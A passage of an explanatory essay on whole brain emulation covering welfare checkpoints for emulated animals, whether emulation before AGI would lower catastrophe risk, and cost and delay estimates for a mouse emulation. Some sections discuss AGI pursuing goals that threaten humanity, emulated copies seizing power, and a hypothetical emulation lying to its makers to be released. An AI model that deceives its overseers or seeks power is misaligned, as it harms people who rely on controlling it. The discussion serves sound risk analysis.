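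Compute providers could ask customers to declare any whole-brain model of a vertebrate. This might work for mouse models but not for fly models, which run on ordinary computers. Providers can see how much computing power a customer rents but not what the program does, so the scheme would depend on honest declarations and occasional audits. Chomanski suggests that monitoring energy use might help to find secret laboratories. This could plausibly detect a large mouse programme, but not a worm emulation.

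Committees may also lack the expertise to judge what a team shows them, since few people can both read a spiking network's code and recognize how a mouse behaves in pain. Chomanski points out that there is little good evidence on whether institutional review boards protect research participants, and that licensing bodies can come to serve the interests of the people they license. He also considers letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages, though this would give them a financial interest in abuse occurring.

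A single national or international panel would deal with the shortage of experts better than hundreds of local committees, because very few teams will reach the vertebrate checkpoint in the next several years. The panel could recruit people who favour rival theories of consciousness, and publish its reasons so that others could criticise them. Capture by the teams under review is harder to prevent in a small field where people know each other, but paying the panel from a common fund and limiting members' terms would help.

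Controlling data is the strongest way to enforce checkpoints, because a mouse team cannot work without a brain scan, and very few organisations will be able to make one. Whoever holds the scan could release it only to teams that have passed the relevant checkpoint and agreed not to share it. Biologists already share some human genetic data on similar terms. But open data let researchers all over the world study the fly's brain without asking permission, and restricting the mouse scan would shut some of them out. The holder could reduce this problem by publishing the wiring of separate regions openly and restricting only the files needed to assemble a whole brain. The funders of the first complete mouse scan should settle these terms before imaging begins, because they can't recall the data once people have downloaded it.

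## Whether reaching brain emulation before AGI would be safer

Reviews, short runs and simulated anaesthesia slow a project. Some supporters of brain emulation consider this a serious problem, because they hope to finish a human emulation before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work without copying a brain. They fear that an AGI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and they expect emulated people to be safer. If they are right, delaying the research to protect emulated mice could increase the risk to everyone.

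### The case for speed

The hope that reaching brain emulation before AGI would be safer was one reason for the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire, held when many people had begun to expect AGI sooner. Foresight Institute lists three conditions for the strategy to work: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the extra speed must not create other risks or ethical problems. An emulation programme that caused large-scale suffering would fail the last condition, so welfare measures are part of the strategy, even if they slow the research.

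But Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, warned at the workshop that moral and regulatory bottlenecks could slow work on emulation for alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match human values. She thought emulation could be useful for that effort. She had recently cut her forecast for the arrival of dangerous AI from ten years to five, or about 2028.

An emulated person is attractive mainly because she would start with human motives. Nobody knows how to specify good values for an AGI, but a faithful copy of a kind person would already have that person's values. For this reason, Salamon calls emulations a relatively known quantity in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Nick Bostrom considered three possible benefits in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary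 of the chapter: people would understand how emulations perform, emulations would inherit human values, and the rise to superhuman intelligence might be slower.

Emulated researchers could also help to align later AI. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If the leader ran emulated researchers a thousand times faster than real time, that lead would give the researchers 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. Faster computers would speed up the researchers as well as the AI programs they studied, so the programs would not become harder to keep up with.

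The size of this advantage depends heavily on how fast the emulations run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the LessWrong forum, estimates a limit of five times real time. At that speed, a four-year lead would give the researchers 20 subjective years, which is still useful but a much weaker reason to hurry.

### Why arriving first might not help

An emulation project could make AI more dangerous long before it finished a human emulation. Salamon points out that emulation needs better computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which would also speed up brain-inspired AI. Bostrom thought this side effect was probably bad. An AI developer could use a rule for how neurons learn without copying the rest of a person's mind, including whatever makes that person kind. Using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation adds to the problem,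 because the training may make the model more capable without making it more human.

Others doubt that emulation research would speed up AI much. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a discussion in which Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that it might not help AI research very much, since copying a brain does not require understanding its algorithms. The history of AI so far supports them. The LessWrong memo reviews the major innovations in deep learning and finds a strong influence from neuroscience in only two: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used to process images. It estimates that spending an extra $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day.

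This record is weaker evidence about a project close to succeeding. Neuroscientists have never been able to pass on a detailed account of how a brain learns, but such a project would need one, since an emulation that cannot form memories is of little use as a researcher. A map of the wiring seems less dangerous to publish than a working set of learning rules. Adding learning to a model already deserves a checkpoint for welfare reasons, and the reviewers could consider the risk of publishing the learning rules at the same time.

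Emulation researchers would have to decide how much to publish. Thiergart stressed the importance of keeping technical insights confidential. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively favoured open research because they thought openness would make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it. They thought openness might be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure.

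Even a finished emulation would have human motives only at first. Salamon notes that someone could save an emulation at a moment of peak productivity and keep reloading it, or that a government could do the same to keep a person's goals fixed. Copies of one person might seize power together. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes evolutionary pressures favouring groups of related copies that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. At Foresight's 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that successful emulations would start with human values but that selection among them could cause those values to drift (Rao, 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). She thought people might be able to prevent harmful drift by shaping the emulations' environment.

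Small errors in copying could matter as much as deliberate changes. Drugs and minor genetic differences already alter people's personalities, and the LessWrong memo says an inaccurate emulation might resemble someone who is drunk or insane. Bostrom warned that keeping a person's values might take a more accurate copy than making an emulation that can do paid work. A company in a hurry could stop at the less accurate copy. He also doubted that human nature is a good template, since people are often not very nice.

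AGI would still follow, perhaps sooner, because emulated researchers could help to build it. Bostrom expected this second transition to be less explosive than AGI arriving in a world without emulations. The gap in ability between the AGI and those trying to control it would be smaller, and control would probably be easier. But people would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. If r is the risk of catastrophe when AGI comes first, e is the risk from emulations themselves, and a is the risk from AGI once emulations exist, then arriving first reduces the total risk by

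B = r − [e + (1 − e)a]

Suppose r is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent. If emulations cut the later risk from AGI to 10 per cent, the total risk is 14.5 per cent and B is 5.5 percentage points. If they cut it only to 18 per cent, the total risk is 22.1 per cent and B is −2.1 points, so emulation would increase the total risk even though it made AGI safer.

Bostrom thought that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but he was unsure whether it reduces the combined risk of both. He thought promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that unaided humans can control AGI, worries little about brain-inspired AI, and expects emulation and AGI to arrive at about the same time.

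### The ethics of making an emulation safe

Making an emulation safe may require treating it terribly. Bradley and Saad develop this argument through Emma, a fictional human emulation. Her makers can't rely on asking her whether her goals are good, because she might lie to be released. So they trick her into believing she has escaped and watch what she does. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory and adjust her brain. They make her anxious or afraid when she has unwelcome thoughts, and they stage betrayals and bereavements to see whether her values hold. One stage lasts just under two calendar years but about 10 million subjective years, and later tests on her copies take about 10 billion subjective years.

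Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including deception, brainwashing, constant surveillance, confinement and the destruction of copies. Some are hard to separate from the goal. For example, a test of how Emma would behave if she were free works only if she believes she is free while her makers still control her.

Bradley and Saad consider two defences. Emma's makers might compensate her with large amounts of pleasure, but a manager who punches a colleague can't justify it by pointing to an earlier pay rise, and pleasure for a later Emma does nothing for the copies already deleted. The makers might also say that a less ethical rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, the companies create the race they fear. They admit this doesn't settle the matter, and a company that stops alone may just lose to a worse one.

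Emma is an unusually bad case because she starts as an average of many people's brains and needs a huge amount of correction. An accurate copy of one volunteer would need much less correction, and the volunteer could consent before the scan. The argument is therefore weaker against a careful project, though the copy might later withdraw that consent. The argument still applies to one of Salamon's suggestions, to test people repeatedly by restarting them from the same saved state and then give them tightly controlled roles. She acknowledged that moral objections might rule this out.

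The argument also challenges the case that emulations would be safer. If being human makes emulations trustworthy, they should need little of what happens to Emma, so needing it would mean that their human motives were a poor safeguard.

Bradley and Saad want developers to delay systems like Emma until they have resolved these problems. They argue that even a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a person's would mean her treatment needs justification, so they do not require certainty that she is conscious. The most ambitious policy they discuss is a worldwide moratorium on both emulations and deep-learning systems more advanced than today's. They concede that this may be unrealistic, and also suggest bans on particular designs, research funding, legal protections and a tax on using AI in ways that would be mistreatment if it has interests. Slowing only emulation could change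 which technology comes first, the main danger that supporters of speed fear, but a moratorium that delayed both equally would not.

### The race at the end of 2026

AI is far ahead of brain emulation. The LessWrong memo estimates that the world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development. It also cites a forecast that the computing power available for AI would more than double during 2026, to the equivalent of about 40 million Nvidia H100 chips.

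Emulation has no comparable momentum. Nobody has emulated even a worm, and Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on emulation worldwide. According to the memo, spending on it is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

Participants at the 2024 workshop were more hopeful about what funding could achieve. Rao reports their rough estimate that a high-fidelity human emulation would take about ten years and $2–4 billion. A cheaper model, trained on recordings of a person's brain and behaviour, might take seven years and $1–2 billion. Not all participants agreed on these figures. They also listed greater uncertainty about consciousness as a risk of the cheaper model, so choosing it to save time could make its welfare harder to protect.

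*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts AGI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, with human emulation coming later. The difficulty of scanning is mostly scale. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a type that nobody yet makes in such numbers. The memo treats learning as the critical uncertainty, because researchers need to know how synapses change over hours and days, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue.

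AI may remove many of these obstacles. Bradley and Saad expect that it could automate parts of emulation research, and participants in 2024 thought that better AI tools could shorten their timelines considerably. But the largest gains would come from AI that can do most of a scientist's work, and by then AGI would have arrived or nearly arrived. The memo estimates that even with superintelligent help, a human emulation would take six months if everything went well, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and a team would want to succeed with a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it.

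The memo also argues that emulations probably wouldn't be much use by then. Running one would cost around $40,000 an hour, 40 to 200 times as much as a skilled person's work. These figures are rough, and an AI model mostly wrote the appendices that support them. The memo favors AI systems over emulations partly because researchers can see more of what happens inside AI systems. This argument is weaker than it looks, because programmers can read every variable in an emulation too, so it depends on which of the two researchers will understand better.

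### When a delay matters

Suppose that emulation helps only if it arrives before AGI, and that the size of its lead makes no difference. Let E be the date on which emulation would arrive without a delay, and A the date on which AGI arrives. Without a delay, emulation helps whenever A is later than E. With a delay of D, it helps only if A is later than E + D. The delay therefore loses the benefit only if AGI arrives between those two dates:

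expected cost of the delay = B × P(E < A ≤ E + D)

B is the reduction in risk from the earlier formula, and P is the probability of the event in brackets. If AGI would have come first anyway, or would come long after the delayed emulation, the delay does not increase the risk.

In the first scenario, no one slows AI development. If human emulation would arrive in 20 years, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year until it does, then AGI is more likely than not within seven years, and emulation has only a 12 per cent chance of arriving first. Delaying emulation by a year would let AGI arrive first in a tenth of those cases, lowering emulation's chance by 1.2 percentage points.

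Now suppose that governments ban more powerful AI soon after the first AGI, and that researchers use the AI they already have to build an emulation in 12 months. The ban lasts 12 months on average, with the same chance of collapsing in any month. The race is now against the end of the ban, so that date replaces A in the formula. The LessWrong memo shows that a short delay does the most damage when the expected length of the ban equals the time needed to build the emulation, as it does here. With D in months,

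P = e^(−1) − e^(−(12 + D)/12)

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not the risk from emulations.

| Delay to the first human emulation | Chance that it loses the race: no ban | Chance that it loses the race: 12-month ban |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3% | 8% |
| 1 year | 1.2% | 23% |
| 5 years | 5% | 37% |

If B is 5.5 percentage points, as in the earlier example, a year's delay raises the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.1 points without a ban and by about 1.3 points with one. But if B is −2.1 points, a year's delay under the ban lowers the risk by about half a point. A planner therefore can't tell whether delay is harmful without first deciding whether early emulation would be good.

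Two further effects strengthen the case for delay. B includes only the danger to people, so a planner should also subtract any harm to the emulations, which could be enormous if their makers treated them like Emma. The formula also leaves out any effect of the delay on the date of AGI. If emulation research contributes to AI progress, slowing that research would postpone AGI slightly.

The memo gives only a 1 per cent chance that emulations are useful for safety and governments agree to a ban. It assumes, generously, that getting emulations in time would in that case cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. On those figures, delaying the emulation by three months raises the overall risk by about one in 12,000, which amounts to more than 600,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone. This gives someone who is confident that emulations would help good reason to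 care about a three-month delay, but not someone who thinks they are as likely to do equal harm.

However, D is the delay to the first human emulation, and delaying a fly or mouse experiment today may barely change it. The memo estimates that everything the field does before AGI would save one month of later work if AGI arrives in five years and two months if it arrives in ten, so each extra year of research by the entire field would save about six days. Even under the 12-month ban, a six-day delay would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of changing the outcome of the race from a win to a loss.

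Any delay during the rush itself would postpone emulation by the same amount. A team that began designing its alarms and simulated anaesthetics only after a ban had started could lose months when they mattered most. Anyone who wants emulation to arrive in time should therefore want researchers to develop and test the welfare measures now, while a month's delay matters little.

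## What the welfare measures cost in time: a worked plan for a mouse emulation

The welfare measures would probably add between six months and three years to a mouse emulation that would otherwise take seven to fifteen years. The delay is small because much of the welfare work can be done while microscopes scan the brain. Published figures cover the scanning time fairly well, but almost all the later estimates are assumptions, because nobody has published a schedule for fitting and testing a mouse model.

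### From the 2023 estimate to the current one

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report from the medical research charity, set a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. Its main obstacle was proofreading, the correction of tracing errors by hand. Proofreading a whole mouse brain would have taken about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, breaks down the costs:

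- $300 million for five years of imaging
- $800 million for two years of aligning the images and tracing neurons by software
- $7–21 billion for 7 to 15 years of proofreading

These figures are now out of date. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a mouse map would take about five years and $100 million. He bases this on three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. They can label neurons with protein "barcodes" that show up as different colours. And PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

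An 80-fold cut would reduce Wellcome's 100,000 person-years of proofreading to 1,250. Schons also gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain would need about 3,300 person-years. Five hundred proofreaders could finish in two and a half to seven years, and could do some of the work while imaging continues. The same cut lowers the cost of proofreading to $90–260 million, so $100 million for the whole map looks optimistic. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a safer figure for a budget.

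The time estimate depends heavily on that 80-fold saving. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested a different tool on the male fly's nervous system and found that it could provide 90 per cent of the value of one proofreading step for a fifth of the cost. The two tools start from different baselines, so their savings aren't directly comparable. But if a mouse team cut Wellcome's figure only fivefold, it would still need 20,000 person-years. The fly's brain is also the largest anyone has mapped, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, by January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 axons in the best-studied cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which holds about 120,000 neurons.

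Imaging time depends mainly on how many microscopes a project can buy. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculated that $100 million would buy 200 electron microscopes of a fast new design, which could image a mouse brain in 0.69 years if they never stopped. At 65 per cent uptime they would need about a year. Slicing could then take longer than imaging, since one automated slicing machine would need more than eight years. About ten would have to work in parallel, each on its own slab of the brain.

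### Recording, fitting and computing

A mouse project can't wait for a recording of the whole brain. Microscopes can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a full recording would require sampling 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is 700 times as much data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that past progress was about fivefold per decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 40 years.

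The team will have to record samples and infer the rest from the scan. Collecting the samples is fairly quick. Recording 75,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of cortex took 14 sessions over six days. Learning to make the inference is now the slowest step. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and nobody has published an estimate of how long this step will take.

Working out the learning rules could cost even more than the map. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a million measurements of how neurons change over time would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements a model needs. The first mouse emulation may therefore have fixed connections, with learning added later.

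Computing is the easy part. The simplest model of a whole mouse brain would run on about 20 graphics processors (GPUs), according to Schons.

| Step | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging, tracing and proofreading | 5 years | 10 years | Sourced: Schons (low), Wellcome (high) |
| Recording from living mice | 1 year | 3 years | Assumed; alongside the map |
| Inferring how neurons behave and fitting the model | 7 years | 15 years | Assumed; starts with the map and ends 2 to 5 years after it |
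| Setting up computers | Under 1 year | Under 1 year | Assumed; alongside the map |
| **Emulation without welfare measures** | **7 years** | **15 years** | Set by the slowest step |

A project that started in 2027 would finish between 2034 and 2042. This fits Schons's forecast that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, though he says it could easily arrive ten years later and cost ten times as much.

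### The delay from each measure

One welfare measure is to emulate smaller animals before the mouse, and engineers would do most of this anyway. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the post announcing the report, calls faithful emulation of small brains "the necessary first step" toward larger ones in its summary. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and that work can run alongside the mouse scan. The measure adds time only if reviewers want explanations for faults in the fly model that engineers would otherwise work around. Six months is a reasonable upper limit for that. In an unlucky case, the mouse map would be ready after five years and the fly emulation after eight, leaving a three-year gap. Engineers would probably wait through much of that gap anyway, because they need the small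 animals to test their methods of inference.

The team can start with individual circuits, modeling the retina and pieces of cortex from existing data during the scan. It needs the map before it can join the parts of the scanned brain. The order proposed earlier joins them in five steps, from connecting the visual cortex and thalamus to adding the pain circuits and a body. If each step adds two weeks to two months compared with assembling everything at once, the total delay is about two to ten months.

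**Slow and short runs.** Suppose tuning and testing the whole brain takes 80 to 320 simulated hours. Running at a tenth of real time adds 30 to 120 days. Each new version also runs in short bursts, with a check after each. If the checks take one working day per version, 20 versions add a month and 60 add three. Together, these measures add two to seven months. The delay would be shorter for a detailed model that runs slowly anyway.

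**Anaesthetised testing**, in which the team matches the emulation to sedated mice at several doses and then wakes it in stages, might take one to three months. Recording from the sedated mice causes no delay if the team does it before the scan. If the team wants recordings from the same mouse it scans, it can't repeat them afterwards.

Most test development can happen years before the mouse emulation exists. It delays the project only if a measure of consciousness fails at the last moment and the team has to recalibrate it, which might take three months.

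The fly and zebrafish checkpoint reviews take place during the scan, so they don't delay the project. The whole project does have to wait for the review before the team joins cortex to thalamus. That wait is one month if the reviewers answer promptly and perhaps four if they ask for another experiment.

| Measure | Low delay | High delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller animals first | 0 months | 6 months | Assumed; the 3 to 8 years for the animals themselves is sourced |
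| Circuits first | 2 months | 10 months | Assumed time per join |
| Slow and short runs | 2 months | 7 months | Calculated from assumed hours and versions |
| Anaesthetised testing | 1 month | 3 months | Assumed |
| Test development | 0 months | 3 months | Assumed |
| Checkpoints | 1 month | 4 months | Assumed |
| **Total delay** | **6 months** | **33 months** | Sum |
| **Whole project with the measures** | **7.5 years** | **17.75 years** | Sum |

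The totals are probably somewhat too high, because the team could do some of this work in parallel, such as testing one join under anaesthesia while preparing the next. The table also leaves out any time the measures might save by catching faults early. Keeping on 100 people at $200,000 a year each through the delay would cost $10–55 million, or 1 to 6 per cent of a $1 billion project.

These totals depend on the team starting its fly work before the mouse map is ready. Waiting for the map would add three to eight years.

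In the worst case for the delay formula, the human emulation is also 33 months late. On the earlier figures without a ban on AI, the chance that this delay loses the race to AGI is 3.1 per cent. If early emulation would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5.5 percentage points, the delay raises that risk by about 0.17 points. With the six-month delay, the increase is about 0.03 points.

### If scanning becomes cheap

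Light microscopes could map a mouse brain much faster. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the fastest ones, combined with the best methods for expanding tissue, could scan a human brain in 16,000 microscope-years. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about six microscope-years. Six such microscopes would cost at most $1.5 million and could finish in a year, though several rounds of staining would multiply the time. Nobody has yet combined the two techniques at the resolution needed.

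Payne, whose non-profit E11 Bio develops the protein barcodes, predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be possible within five years at a hundredth of the cost. The plan was to increase the imaged volume about tenfold each year. E11's published demonstration covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, so reaching a whole mouse brain would take between four and five tenfold increases. Planners can judge the forecast by checking whether the imaged volume grows about tenfold each year.

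The welfare measures would add much more delay if cheaper scanning cut the time needed to map the mouse brain to two years, because the fly and fish work would no longer fit within that time. A team that started everything at once would wait another one to six years for the smaller animals. The other measures would bring the total delay to between 18 months and just over eight years, which a team under commercial pressure would be unlikely to accept. The remedy is to fund the fly and fish emulations now, before anyone commits to a mouse scan, since each year's head start removes up to a year of waiting. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of such a project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

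Falling prices would also weaken control over the data. Payne thinks later mouse connectomes could cost as little as $10 million each. Many institutions could afford that, so restricting access to the first scan would protect fewer emulated mice.

### If a rival skips the measures

A rival with the same map and no welfare measures would finish 6 to 33 months sooner. A rival that had to make its own map would need about five years at present speeds, which is longer than the delay. The careful team can therefore take its precautions and still finish first, as long as nobody else is already scanning and it doesn't release the complete map before its own emulation is ready.

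If a rival does have the data, the careful team should give up the slow speed first. Running at real time would save one to four months without adding simulated hours, and automatic stops would still limit the harm from faults they can detect. The team should speed up only after those stops have caught every fault that engineers planted to test them. It should keep the limits on simulated time and copies, because relaxing those increases the welfare risk in direct proportion.

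### If reviewers refuse

The longest delay would come from a refusal just before the team joins cortex to thalamus. If the reviewers decide that the errors in the connection strengths are too large, and the stored images contain the missing information, the team might correct the model in 3 to 12 months. If the scan never captured that information, perhaps because nobody stained for an important receptor, the team would need a second brain and about five more years. Most of that delay would not be due to the review, because a model with such large errors would probably have shown runaway activity once it ran, and the team would have had to go back anyway.

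A pilot scan would reduce this danger. A facility that can image a mouse brain in five years can image 10 cubic millimetres in about six weeks, and 500 proofreaders working at PATHFINDER's speed could correct the result in about two months. Before scanning the rest, the team could check whether it can infer the connection strengths accurately enough. If there is a one in ten chance that the full scan would miss something essential, the expected loss is six months, so a pilot that reliably catches the problem would save more time on average than it takes.

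Reviewers might also refuse permanently. The project would by then have spent perhaps a few hundred million dollars on a map that other neuroscientists could still use, but not the money for running the emulation. Funders should release that money only after the checkpoint, so that a committed budget doesn't put pressure on reviewers to approve the run.

### Plans that comply only on paper

A reviewer should first ask which dates would change if the fly emulation failed. If the mouse runs would begin on the same day either way, the fly work isn't protecting any mice. The same applies if the plan counts the fly stage as complete once a virtual fly walks, or if every possible result at a checkpoint would count as a pass.

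A schedule with no delay is also suspicious. Joining the parts, waking the emulation in stages and running it slowly all happen after the map is complete, so a team that plans to do them properly will set aside months for them. A schedule with no recordings of anaesthetised mice before the scan is another warning sign, because the team will have little to compare its sedated emulation with.

Wording can weaken the welfare measures. A limit of one hour a day means little if it refers to clock time instead of simulated time. A team might call its model an "average mouse" or a "simulation" to escape a checkpoint, so the reviewer should judge the model by what it contains, whatever its label.

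The computing bill provides an independent check on what the team reports. An emulation running at a tenth of real time on 20 GPUs uses 16,000 GPU-hours to simulate 80 hours. If the bill shows 160,000, the team may have run a more detailed model or run the emulation for ten times as long as it reported.

Simulated time is easiest to lose track of during fitting, because tuning a model means running it many times. Trying 10,000 combinations of settings for one simulated minute each takes 167 simulated hours, about twice the low-case allowance for all tuning and testing of the whole brain. A team that logs only its formal experiments could leave out most of what an emulated mouse might experience.
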